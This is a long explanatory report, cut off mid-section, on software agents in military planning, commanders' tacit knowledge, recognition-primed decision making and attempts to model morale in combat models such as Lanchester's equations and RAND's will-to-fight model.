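# Military planning with software agents: what the software can use and what commanders know

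## What can planning software see, and what does a commander know besides?

Military planning turns an order into instructions that units can carry out. Armed forces now give part of that work to software agents, which are programs that carry out a task for a person, such as finding a route or drafting a plan, with some freedom in how they do it. A software agent works with electronically stored information and sensor data, such as maps, unit positions and vehicle speeds. Commanders also consider the morale of their troops, the effect of an attack on an alliance, and whether a town matters to both sides far more than its position would justify. They draw on years of experience, most of which they have never written down. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh described this mismatch in 1999, when their own planning agents were laboratory prototypes. By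 2026 the US military was using planning software in war.

### Commander, staff and plan

A commander is the officer who holds authority over a force and answers for what it does. In anything larger than a small unit, the commander has a staff who gather information, work out plans and write orders. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), staffs exist because no one person can absorb the hourly changes in intelligence, the state of friendly units, terrain and supply while new decisions keep arriving. Each section of the staff therefore tracks one part of the situation and keeps a "running estimate" of it, which turns raw information into a judgment the commander can use.

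Suppose a brigade receives an order to take a bridge by Thursday morning. Its staff begins with mission analysis, in which it works out its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks. The task is to take the bridge. A limit might be a ban on shelling the town beside it, and a fact might be how much weight the bridge can bear. The staff might assume that the enemy's reserve will stay where it is, and identify a risk that the fuel trucks will fall behind. It then prepares several candidate plans, called courses of action, such as going in by the north road, fording the river downstream, or waiting a day for more artillery. The commander picks one and issues a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, called the commander's intent, so that subordinates know what to aim for when the plan no longer fits.

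Much of this work is drudgery. Breaking Defense (2025) described planning data scattered over ageing, incompatible computer systems, so that staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling it together before they can work out a course of action. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes the same complaint from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven. Speaking from memory, and about intelligence work more than planning, he estimated that 97 percent of the time went on getting the data and 3 percent on analysing it.

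A planning agent does the part of planning that a computer can calculate. The simplest kind is a route-planning agent, which finds or checks a path across a map for a given set of vehicles. Payne, Lenox and colleagues describe theirs in *Agent-Based Team Aiding in a Time Critical Task*. For each point on a digital map, the program looked up the terrain and how fast the platoon could cross it. A platoon moves no faster than its slowest vehicle, so if $v_i(t)$ is the speed of vehicle $i$ on terrain $t$, the platoon's speed is $v(t) = \min_i v_i(t)$, and the platoon cannot cross ground that stops any one of its vehicles. The program used that speed to give every point a weight. It then found the route with the lowest total weight using a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that works outward from the start, always extending the lowest-weight partial route found so far, until it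 reaches the destination. Payne and colleagues note that people draw routes easily but find it very hard to calculate path lengths, vehicle speeds or fuel consumption.

The software's choice of route depends on the penalty assigned to each road, though. For example, the quickest way to a bridge might run through a village whose elders are close to changing sides, and the brigade commander might prefer not to drive forty tanks past their doors. The map includes no penalty for that, so unless somebody adds one, the software will send the tanks down the main street.

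### The infosphere argument

Terri Lenox, Terry Payne, Susan Hahn, Michael Lewis and Katia Sycara (1999) described this difficulty in general terms in *MokSAF*, which shares its name with their planning simulation. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. They used "infosphere" to mean the information available to software agents because it is stored electronically or comes in through sensors. They included the characteristics of the terrain, the location and capabilities of enemy forces, the direct objectives of the mission, and the constraints of military doctrine.

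They argue that, inside the infosphere, software agents can make plans, criticise them and predict their consequences more accurately and in finer detail than a human commander can. But an agent cannot consider a matter outside the infosphere until the commander captures it "in physical terms". This report uses "translation" to mean re-expressing a commander's concern as a zone, rule, number or text that planning software can use.

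By their account, morale, the political impact of actions "or inaction", and the symbolic importance of particular actions and objectives all lie outside what the software can use. These are intangible factors, with no agreed unit or record. Including inaction is sensible, since a force that stays in barracks while a neighbouring town burns also has a political effect. Mission objectives that are complex or vaguely specified lie outside too, as does the large store of experience that commanders, like other professionals, have and cannot easily quantify.

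Two later papers from the same group restate the argument with small changes. Payne and colleagues draw the border by type of information, with generally quantitative information inside it and qualitative information that is hard to make precise outside. In *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, Lewis, Sycara and Payne say that agents have "privileged access" to masses of digital information, while the commander has a privileged understanding of the intangible constraints. They also loosen the condition for crossing the border. Information from outside must be re-expressed in "agent-accessible terms", which need not be physical. This wording suits current software better than the original did. A route planner of 1999 needed the information as a shape on a map. A language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to read, write and reason in ordinary language, can take in a typed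 paragraph about the village elders as it stands. The border therefore depends on the kind of agent, although a model that can read the paragraph may still give it the wrong weight.

The 1999 report says that software agents have access to all the information in the infosphere, but the route-planning agent it describes used only the terrain map, the list of vehicles and any areas the commander had marked. It did not use enemy positions or doctrine, although the report places both in the infosphere. Storing information electronically is also not enough to make it usable by software. Richards and Arrington report that before a 2025 trial of planning software at Nellis Air Force Base, the vendor of one tool normalised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material. So even tangible information, such as fuel states and aircraft numbers, needs some translation.

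The paper asserts its list of what the software can't see without citing any study of commanders. In its experiments, volunteers planned routes with different kinds of help from an agent. The experiments tested ways of getting intangible constraints into the software, but not whether morale or symbolism must always start out beyond its reach. The list is plausible, and most officers would probably recognise it, but it puts very different things under one label.

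### Three reasons why something may be missing

Payne and colleagues' examples of intangible constraints include an instruction to stay out of a suspected minefield and a fuel depot that a second commander is already using. Mines and fuel depots are physical objects, and these constraints count as intangible only because the planning agent has no entry for them. The honour of a regiment presents a commander with a different kind of problem. A consideration can be missing from the software for at least three separate reasons.

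Planning software can miss a minefield simply because nobody has entered it into the system. For example, a patrol may have seen disturbed earth beside a track but recorded it only in a notebook. Once someone marks the area on the digital map, a route planner can avoid it just as it avoids a lake. More sensors, better reporting and patient data entry can fill such gaps. This can be expensive, and a mark on a map doesn't show how strongly the patrol suspected mines, but there is no fundamental obstacle.

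A second possibility is that the person who knows something cannot state it. Suppose a battalion commander listens to a company's evening radio report and becomes sure that the company will not manage another attack, although the words of the report are routine. When the operations officer asks what gave it away, the commander mentions the tone of voice, then concedes that this is not quite it. Knowledge that someone has gained from experience and uses, but has not stated or cannot fully state, is called tacit knowledge. Theorists disagree about how much of it anyone could put into words. If an officer could explain a judgment but nobody has asked, the problem is a missing record, and an interview would fix it. If the officer cannot explain it, an interview will produce a tidy story that may have little to do with how the officer reached the judgment, and software would have to learn from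 the officer's past decisions instead.

The missing item may also be a value judgment. Payne and colleagues mention a rule for training exercises: avoid routes near schools during term time, unless the platoon has only light vehicles. A database can hold the position of every school, the dates of every term and the weight of every vehicle, but those facts don't determine how long a detour is worth making to keep tanks away from children. Somebody with authority had to decide that before the rule existed, and more sensor data would not have settled it. The same kind of judgment arises in war, with higher stakes. Even if a staff could perfectly forecast the consequences of holding a town that an ally regards as sacred, the commander, or the commander's government, would still have to choose whether to hold it.

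This third reason is the most contested, because the need for someone to decide is easily mistaken for a need for a human to decide. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, separates intelligence (the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information) from judgment, and argues that judgment matters more as machines make intelligence plentiful. But Smith does not assume that strategic reasoning has to be human, and leaves open whether AI could one day exercise judgment too. The school rule shows only that more data about schools, terms and vehicles would not have removed the need for a choice.

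A concern can be missing from the software for all three reasons at once. When a brigade is tired, its sickness figures may never have reached headquarters, its sergeants may sense a mood that they cannot describe, and how much more to ask of the soldiers is a choice about their lives. Calling the whole problem "morale" and declaring it beyond the reach of computers would hide the fact that a clerk could supply the missing figures in an afternoon. Those figures would still not capture what the sergeants sense or settle how much to ask of the soldiers. The later sections examine which reason applies, and to how much of each matter, starting with the commander's experience and then covering morale, political effect and symbolic importance.

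### Planning agents in service in 2026

The most widely used military system of this kind is Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings intelligence feeds together on one map and can propose and rank ways of striking a target. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Its users can compare the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, the same kinds of quantities that the 1999 route planner handled. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) notes that every US combatant command uses the system. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping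 US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. The strike figure measures pace and doesn't show how well anyone weighed the political effect of the strikes. NATO's own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June, and NATO has cleared it for missions as well as exercises (NATO, 2026).

Newer systems do more of the staff's work. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". An earlier project, Thunderforge, was to provide planning tools that use language models, first to the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025). General-purpose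 chatbots are spreading too. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform, gained 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). In August it added a version of ChatGPT that staffs can use for document-heavy planning.

When software produces options in seconds, a commander who needs ten minutes to explain a concern to it may be tempted not to bother. In July 2026 the US Army tried out COA-GPT, an experimental planner that generates and compares courses of action, at Fort Irwin in California. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems was a major scientific hurdle. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that one method being tested lets leaders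 draw on a shared map, which is also how MokSAF's users marked areas for their agents to avoid.

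## What is a commander's tacit knowledge, and can it be written down?

A battalion commander may sense from a routine radio report that a company can no longer fight, but struggle to explain why. Similarly, most people can tell from a friend's voice on the telephone that the friend is tired, but few could say what they heard. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, summarized the general point as "we can know more than we can tell". He was thinking mainly of scientists. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts his argument that hunches and informed guesses are part of scientists' exploratory work, even when the scientists cannot state them as propositions.

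Polanyi's remark doesn't explain why people can't put some of what they know into words, and a staff that wants to get a commander's knowledge into planning software needs to know why. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it.

### Unstated, bodily and collective knowledge

Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. Much of what they learned from one another was what he now calls relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Suppose a brigade commander once sat in a column at the bridge and saw its eastern ramp flood after two days of rain. He has never mentioned it because he assumes everyone knows. Software can have this knowledge as soon as somebody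 asks him the right question, but the staff don't know there is a question to ask.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that the body has. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle, which Chicago Reference repeats in its description of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. A tank driver has more of this knowledge than a brigade commander, who spends the day reading and talking, but the commander's ability to hear fatigue in a voice may be somatic. Collins thinks people could in principle make such knowledge explicit too. Software might not need the commander's explanation, since a program could learn to detect fatigue from recordings of tired and rested speakers.

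Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals have it only by living in that group. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* reports that Collins compares individuals to parasites that feed on what society knows. His example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on shared standards. A commander relies on such standards all day, for instance to judge whether "hold at all costs" is meant literally, or how far a captain in this division may depart from an order before colleagues call it disobedience.

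Collins believes that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may do it tomorrow. He wrote this before current language models, which learn many social conventions from text without anyone stating them explicitly. Unless someone records a particular division's staff talking and gives the recordings or transcripts to the models, they are less likely to have learned that division's habits, because its officers don't write them down.

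Software could in principle acquire the unstated and the bodily knowledge, but whether it could acquire the collective knowledge is disputed. In practice, the commander can't pass on the three kinds separately because, as Collins points out, they usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. The commander listening to the radio may know that this sergeant always speaks slowly, hear a change of pitch, and know what a proud regiment will admit over an open channel.

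### What the US Army managed to write down

The largest attempt to write down officers' tacit knowledge was a project that the US Army Research Institute ran with West Point and Yale, where the psychologist Robert Sternberg had studied the practical know-how of civilian managers. *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues, 1998) gives several reasons why useful knowledge stays tacit. For example, a battlefield pattern that signals an opportunity may be easier to recognise than to define, and the knowledge relevant to a task may be spread among so many people that no one has all of it.

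For their measurements, though, they used a looser definition. They counted knowledge as tacit if an officer had gained it from personal experience, if it was relevant to action, and if formal training and doctrine gave little help with it. Officers may be able to state knowledge that is tacit in this sense. The definition suited the project, which had to get its material by asking officers, but it also means that we can learn little from the project's success about knowledge that officers cannot state.

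The researchers interviewed 81 officers at platoon, company and battalion level and asked each for a story about an experience that had taught them something about leading. A panel of military experts kept the lessons that met the definition of tacit knowledge. The team then used a large survey to find which of these best separated experienced officers from novices, and expanded those into short scenarios, each with a list of possible responses. In one, a company commander serves under a battalion commander who takes out his anger on whoever brings bad news. The officer taking the test rates each response from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). The responses include over-informing the battalion commander, bringing a solution along with every problem, and telling him as little as possible.

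Such questions have no answer that anyone can look up, so the researchers took ratings from officers whom the Army had singled out through performance reviews, promotion and competitive selection. They scored everyone else by distance from these experts. If $r_j$ is an officer's rating of response $j$, $\bar{e}_j$ the experts' average rating and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the experts' ratings, the score is

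$$D = \frac{1}{s}\sum_j \frac{(r_j - \bar{e}_j)^2}{\sigma_j}$$

where $s$ measures how widely the officer spreads ratings in general, so that people who like extreme numbers don't lose by it. A low score means that the officer thinks like the experts. Suppose the experts give a response 8 on average and an officer gives it 5. That adds 9 to the sum if the experts' standard deviation is 1, but only 4.5 if it is 2. The scoring therefore gives least weight to the responses that good officers disagree about, which is fair to the person taking the test but leaves the hardest judgments nearly out of it.

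Hedlund and colleagues gave the tests to 368 platoon leaders, 163 company commanders and 31 battalion commanders from 44 battalions, and collected ratings of their leadership from the people around them. Platoon leaders whose answers were closer to the experts' got better ratings from their superiors, both overall (a correlation of 0.14) and for dealing with people (0.20). Their peers' ratings were not reliably related to their scores. Company commanders who scored well got somewhat better overall ratings from their peers (0.19), but their superiors' ratings correlated only with their scores on the questions about handling the boss (0.17).

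These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 percent of the variation in ratings. The battalion figure is much higher, at 0.42, but it is based on 24 commanders, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.70. The researchers also acknowledge some circularity. Their experts were officers whose own superiors had rated them highly, so it is not surprising that superiors also favoured the officers who answered like those experts.

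Still, the tests did better than the obvious alternatives. Months in the job predicted nothing at any level. At platoon and company level, the test scores improved the prediction of some ratings even after the researchers controlled for verbal ability and for scores on a similar test made for civilian managers. Among company commanders, higher verbal ability went with lower ratings from subordinates. Officers do seem to learn some useful things on the job that can be written down.

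Every item began as something an officer could tell as a story, so by Collins's scheme the knowledge written down was mostly relational, meaning that officers could have put it into words earlier if someone had asked. Readers of a scenario also learn outright that the battalion commander punishes people who bring bad news, whereas a real captain has to work that out from experience. The researchers covered only leading people and suggested tactics as a subject for later work. A planning agent that stored all the scenarios with the experts' ratings would therefore have plenty of advice on handling a difficult boss but none on tactical decisions such as whether to ford a river.

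### Deciding by recognition

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how experienced commanders of firefighting companies decide under pressure, when they must act too quickly to list and compare their options. The researchers expected the commanders to narrow the choice to two options. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the commanders usually came up with only one.

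Klein explains what they did with the recognition-primed decision model. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible action comes to mind with that recognition. He then imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work in this building. If it would, he gives the order. If he sees a flaw, he changes the plan to remove it, and if he cannot, he imagines the next most plausible action. He stops at the first action that will work and doesn't look for the best.

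A route-planning agent depends on numerical weights. The fire commander may be responding to the colour of the smoke and the age of the building, but he never assigns them numbers that a staff could copy into a program.

However, other people can sometimes identify the cues an expert uses but cannot name. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a newborn unit who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but when the researchers took them through particular incidents in detail, a range of cues emerged. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Members of the team checked the cues with nurses at another hospital, then wrote a training programme for newcomers.

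That is encouraging for anyone who wants to interview commanders, but their judgments are harder to check than a diagnosis of infection in a baby, which a laboratory will confirm or rule out within days. When a commander judges that a company is spent and pulls it out of the line, nobody learns whether it could have attacked again. An interviewer therefore could not tell which cues made the judgment accurate, if it was accurate, and which merely made a good story.

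Software can also learn from an expert's decisions without being given the reasons for them. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people judge the same case differently on different days. This suggests that a program can learn a way of judging that the expert has never put into words, and even improve on it. But Goldberg had the files of 861 patients, each scored on the same 11 scales and independently diagnosed, and no commander leaves behind anything like that many comparable decisions with known right answers.

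### Planning with one course of action

Doctrine has staffs prepare several courses of action and compare them before anyone chooses, which looks odd if experienced commanders decide by recognition. John Schmitt, a former Marine captain, recalls in a memoir, ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, that by unwritten rule the staff presented its favourite as the middle option. Once, the battalion commander picked the wild option instead, reasoning that it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did badly in that day's exercise.

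In *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999), Schmitt and Klein proposed that staffs openly plan the way they already tended to. They had watched Army, Navy and Marine command posts for several years and saw that most staffs ignored the official procedure unless someone was checking. In their model, the commander works out the mission and a rough course of action at the same time, because people often come to understand a problem by trying out a solution. The staff then tests whether the available trucks, guns and aircraft can support the idea, breaks it down into tasks for subordinate units, and plays the plan against several possible enemy responses. The staff writes the orders throughout this process, and whenever a check fails, it returns to an earlier stage to repair or replace the plan.

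This method is attractive because it is fast. Schmitt and Klein report that four officers in a division's planning cell used roughly this method to produce a revised order in 35 minutes. They also say they never saw a course of action fail outright in the wargame, and they conclude that earlier checks had already caught the bad ones. That may be true, but the result would be the same if staffs tested an idea less strictly because they knew it was the commander's.

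Peter Thunholm (2006), in *The Planning Under Time pressure model*, reports controlled tests of a Swedish version. In two experiments, officers using it decided significantly faster than officers using the traditional Swedish procedure. Their plans were about equal in quality in the first experiment and better in the second. They were also more confident in their decisions, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, for reasons Kahneman and Klein give. The results deserve some caution because Thunholm designed the model he was testing and his presentation gives no sample sizes. It is harder to discount his finding that nine out of ten participants had settled on a course of action before the procedure said they should, which made any later comparison of options largely a formality for them.

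The US Army tried the recognitional model at Fort Leavenworth in 2003, with an improvised brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving ones. After two days of training and five of planning, the staff estimated that the model saved 30 percent or more of their time, but they had no measured comparison. Some of them worried that they were rushing the mission analysis to get to the interesting part.

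An Australian study complicates the claim that settling on one idea and improving it reflects expertise. In *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, Kardos and Chapman had two military and three civilian teams plan against the clock and then fight a computer wargame. The teams' behaviour resembled the recognitional model more than the official process. If civilians also plan this way, it may just be what people do when they are short of time, whether or not they have the experience to make the first idea a good one, though five teams are too few to settle the matter. Thunholm's model became the standard one for teaching army and navy officers in Sweden, but Wallin notes in *Rethinking military planning* that units use it mainly at the lower tactical levels, where officers are most likely to have met the situation before.

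Schmitt and Klein also thought software could help work out the details of a plan and write the orders, but not conceive the course of action, which in their view takes a creative spark that no procedure can replace. They offered no test of this. COA-GPT, the planner that the Army tried out in July 2026, already produces courses of action, the part of planning that they wanted to keep for the commander.

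### Does war teach reliable intuition?

All of this assumes that the commander's intuition is worth having, which Daniel Kahneman had reason to doubt. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview, and each time he had a strong sense of how the candidate would turn out. Reports from the officer school showed that his forecasts were close to worthless, but he still felt certain when he made them.

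Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Klein, who studied the successes of experts, spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most points. They conclude that intuition becomes reliable only when the environment contains regular cues to what is happening or will happen next, and the person has had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses meet both conditions fairly well, but people who forecast political events years ahead do not. In Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus among researchers since the 1990s on the general view that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

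Kahneman and Klein describe both war and poker as "highly valid and substantially uncertain" environments, where good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing the result. They don't argue for the comparison, and it is fair for only some of the many tasks in war. Officers who estimate how long a column will take to clear a muddy defile learn the answer the same afternoon, and they get this feedback dozens of times in a career. If they predict whether a town's elders will change sides when tanks drive past their doors, the brigade may have gone home before the outcome is known, and the effect of the tanks is then hard to separate from everything else that happened to the town.

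Even where the cues are regular, commanders get little practice at reading them. Poker players see thousands of hands, and the fire commanders whom Klein studied had more than a decade of experience. In the Army's tacit knowledge study, battalion commanders had been in post for about 15 months on average, and company commanders for about nine. They had held other posts before, but most officers gain most of their experience in exercises, where umpires decide who has been killed and the fighting ends on a schedule. An officer may learn the regularities of exercises very well and mistake them for those of war. Handing routine planning to software could reduce officers' practice further.

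Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, analysed more than 60,000 judgments about present and future states of the world by senior officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he finds them overwhelmingly overconfident. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that when these officials, about 1,900 students at war and defence colleges, put the chance that a statement was true at 90 percent, it was true about 60 percent of the time. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, which suggests that their careers had given them little feedback on the accuracy of such judgments. The study doesn't show that the same people would misjudge a river crossing, because its questions were closer to political forecasting, where Kahneman and Klein would expect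 intuition to do badly.

They call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. A commander may be excellent at judging the state of a tired company but no better than a newspaper reader at judging the mood in an allied capital, and may feel equally certain about both. A staff officer deciding how much weight to give a commander's hunch in the planning software would therefore do better to ask how often the commander has faced such a situation and found out how it ended.

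A poor record on political hunches does not justify preferring a program's forecast. Formulas often predict better than people where cues are weak, because they apply the same rule every time. But Kahneman and Klein list what building one requires, including a body of similar cases, a reliably measurable outcome, and conditions that will not soon change. A staff deciding whether to hold a town sacred to an ally is unlikely to have any of these.

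## Can morale be put into a combat model?

For more than a century, analysts have tried to predict fighting with combat models, which were equations at first and later included computer simulations. A staff can use one to test a course of action. Most of these models treat numbers and weapons in detail but leave out whether the soldiers will go on fighting, even though morale might seem easier to calculate than the importance of a town sacred to an ally. Nobody has a file of similar cases for such a town, but historians know who won most of the thousands of battles that armies have fought.

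Military writers usually use a broader term than morale, "will to fight", meaning the disposition of soldiers and units to fight, keep fighting or stop. Soldiers in very low spirits may still fight stubbornly because they won't abandon one another. In *Will to Fight*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018) call it possibly the most important factor in war, but they found no generally accepted definition of it, or of morale, cohesion or discipline.

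### Why morale is hard to record

In 1916 the German general Erich von Falkenhayn expected that one quick defeat at Verdun would make the French collapse. According to Connable (2022), in *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, he believed this because German intelligence officers had mistaken French troops rotating out of the front line for deserters. The Germans had also questioned French prisoners and found them demoralised, as might be expected of prisoners. The French army held, and the battle lasted ten months.

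Falkenhayn's officers, like every staff, could observe only behaviour and had to infer morale from it. Most of that behaviour has more than one explanation. For example, more soldiers may report sick because they want to avoid the next attack, or because the water is bad.

Asking people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a brigade staff asks each company commander whether the company could attack again tomorrow. An ambitious captain may say yes to avoid looking weak, while a captain who thinks the attack is foolish may say no in the hope of stopping it. Both know what the staff will do with the answer, and their own interests can shape it, which doesn't happen with a fuel gauge reading.

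Even an honest report of morale goes out of date quickly and may not hold for the company next door. A platoon that has slept and eaten is in a different state from one that lost its sergeant an hour ago, and a single figure for the whole battalion doesn't show the difference. Morale may also fail without warning. In *The Will to Fight*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, Bills (2026) notes that one side may have the stronger will for months or years and then crumble after a single engagement. A staff can work out from today's fuel consumption roughly when its tanks will stop, but it has no similar way to predict when a regiment's morale will fail.

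Soldiers already know this. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* still shapes American doctrine, considered the moral elements "among the most important in war" (quoted in McIntyre, 2026, *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption*). By "moral" he meant roughly "psychological". He saw will as a moral force that directs physical force, so counting only the physical force leaves out what directs it. The Marine Corps has since called human will the "chief incalculable" of war, a phrase it borrowed from the British writer B. H. Liddell Hart.

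### A battle that depends on when each side gives up

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the missing information. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known equations of combat during the First World War. Suppose that every soldier can shoot at any soldier on the other side, and that all of them shoot equally well. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of its opponents. If $A$ and $B$ are the sizes of the two forces and $k$ is the rate at which one soldier puts opponents out of action,

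$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -kB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -kA$$

Multiplying the left-hand equation by $A$ and the right-hand one by $B$ makes both right-hand sides equal to $-kAB$. This gives $A\,\frac{dA}{dt} = B\,\frac{dB}{dt}$, so $A^2 - B^2$ stays the same throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law, which implies that a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800 with equal weapons. The constant is $1{,}000^2 - 800^2 = 360{,}000$. If both sides fight to the end, the smaller force is destroyed and the larger one has $\sqrt{360{,}000} = 600$ soldiers left, having lost only 400.

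But armies rarely fight to the last soldier. Suppose instead that the larger force breaks (stops fighting and retreats) after losing 20 percent of its soldiers, and the smaller force breaks after losing 40 percent. When the larger force is down to 800 soldiers, the smaller one still has $\sqrt{800^2 - 360{,}000} \approx 529$. The smaller force has lost only about 34 percent, so it fights on. The larger force retreats and loses the battle, although it still has about 271 more soldiers than the enemy.

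The result is also very sensitive to the break points. The smaller force would give up at 480 soldiers, and by then the larger force would be down to about 768. So the larger force wins only if it can bear losses of a little over 23 percent. Even a staff that knew the numbers and weapons on both sides perfectly, and was fairly sure that the larger force would break after losing between 20 and 25 percent of its soldiers, might be unable to say who would win. An equipment database can supply the starting strengths of 1,000 and 800, and perhaps a value for $k$, but not the break points.

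Real battles don't follow the square law closely. Analysts have tested Lanchester's equations on detailed records of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and the Dupuy Institute, a group that studies combat models, says the equations failed. A fixed break point is also crude, because troops who would accept heavy losses over a week may run after much lighter ones if they think the enemy is behind them. So the example can't be used for forecasting, but it does show that leaving morale out of a model means assuming that both sides will fight until they have lost everyone.

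### Dupuy's multipliers

Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel who became a military historian, put the human element into his calculations as a multiplier. He scored each side's weapons, adjusted the total for circumstances such as terrain and defensive position, and multiplied it by a "combat effectiveness value". This number represents whatever allows one army to get more out of the same weapons than another, such as better leadership, training or morale. He estimated it by comparing how well an army had done in past battles with how well it should have done given its weapons and circumstances.

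The obvious objection is that analysts fit the multiplier after they know the result. If a formula predicts a draw and one side wins comfortably, they can always find a number that corrects the prediction. Calling that number "combat effectiveness" doesn't show that morale or leadership produced the result, because it also includes the effects of everything else the formula missed. The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, acknowledges that the number includes logistics, so a formula that accounted for supply properly might give the Germans of the Second World War a different value, possibly a higher one.

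In the Lanchester example, the smaller force can win for two different reasons. If both sides fight to the end, the 800 can win only if each of them is more than $1{,}000^2 / 800^2 \approx 1.56$ times as effective as an opponent. In the version with break points, they won with no advantage in effectiveness because the other side gave up early. An analyst who knows only who won can't tell which explanation is right, even though the two have different consequences for the next battle.

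The objection is weaker if an analyst calculates the multiplier from one set of battles and uses it to predict others. Dupuy's successors have run similar tests and published their errors. In one set of casualty predictions, the Dupuy Institute counted seven cases in which the attacker's figure was "really off" and five in which the defender's was. But a multiplier is useful for prediction only if the army stays the same, and armies can change within a few years. Bills describes how the Six-Day War of 1967 left Egypt's armed forces demoralised and disgraced. Their officers then discussed the mistakes openly and trained their troops almost continuously. In 1973 the Egyptians surprised Israeli planners with their discipline and resilience, and a multiplier calculated from 1967 would have been badly wrong.

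Many analysts leave out the morale multiplier and count equipment. According to the Dupuy Institute, RAND analysts did this for a board game about a war between NATO and Russia. They based the strength of each ground unit on scores for individual weapons, from tanks down to light machine guns, and added up the scores using the unit's official equipment tables. Anyone can check the figures, but a brigade that would hold its ground gets the same score as one that would run if they have the same weapons.

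### RAND's model of will to fight

The US Army commissioned RAND to do better. The military model that Connable and colleagues produced contains 29 factors and 61 subfactors, arranged in five levels from the individual soldier up to society. The factors include a soldier's desire for revenge, the cohesion of the unit, corruption in the army and the competence of the state's leaders. For a particular battle, analysts can add nine more, such as fatigue, weather and the enemy's reputation. (RAND built a separate model for the will of national governments.)

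For each factor on the list, analysts gather evidence, write an explanation, note what they don't know, and may give a rating from 1 to 20. They also consider how quickly the factor can change. A state's culture changes slowly, so it needs only occasional review, but a unit's access to food, ammunition and medical evacuation can change in the middle of a battle. The ratings help a reader quickly see where a force is weak. If a force is rated low on leadership and discipline but high on training, a staff planning to undermine it would start with its leaders.

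The model is closer to a checklist than to a formula. Connable says that it can explain a force's will to fight but cannot measure it, and that analysts should generally express their findings in writing. A staff that has rated all 29 factors still does not know whether the enemy will break at 20 percent losses or at 40.

A computer simulation does need numbers to represent morale, however. *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019) reports on a review of 62 military and commercial tabletop games and computer simulations. The commercial ones handled morale better. In the computer game *Close Combat*, soldiers feel fear, take cover when fired at, sometimes disobey orders that make no sense, and sometimes flee. Nearly all the simulations the US military has used since the 1960s contained what Hodges and colleagues call "super soldiers".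 One real soldier said that the simulated soldiers in an Army program called OneSAF "needed no rest or sleep". Connable and McNerney wrote in *War on the Rocks* in 2018 that the US military talks about war as a contest of wills but in practice treats it as "a fundamentally mechanical process".

To find out how much the omission mattered, the team added parts of a psychological model to an Army program called the Infantry Warrior Simulation. Steven Silver had developed the model for *Close Combat* in the 1990s. Each simulated soldier enters the fight with fixed traits, such as aggressiveness. His state changes as the enemy shoots at him and his friends are killed or wounded, and he may become frightened enough to delay firing or run away. The researchers ran the same scenarios with and without this addition, for a total of 7,840 runs.

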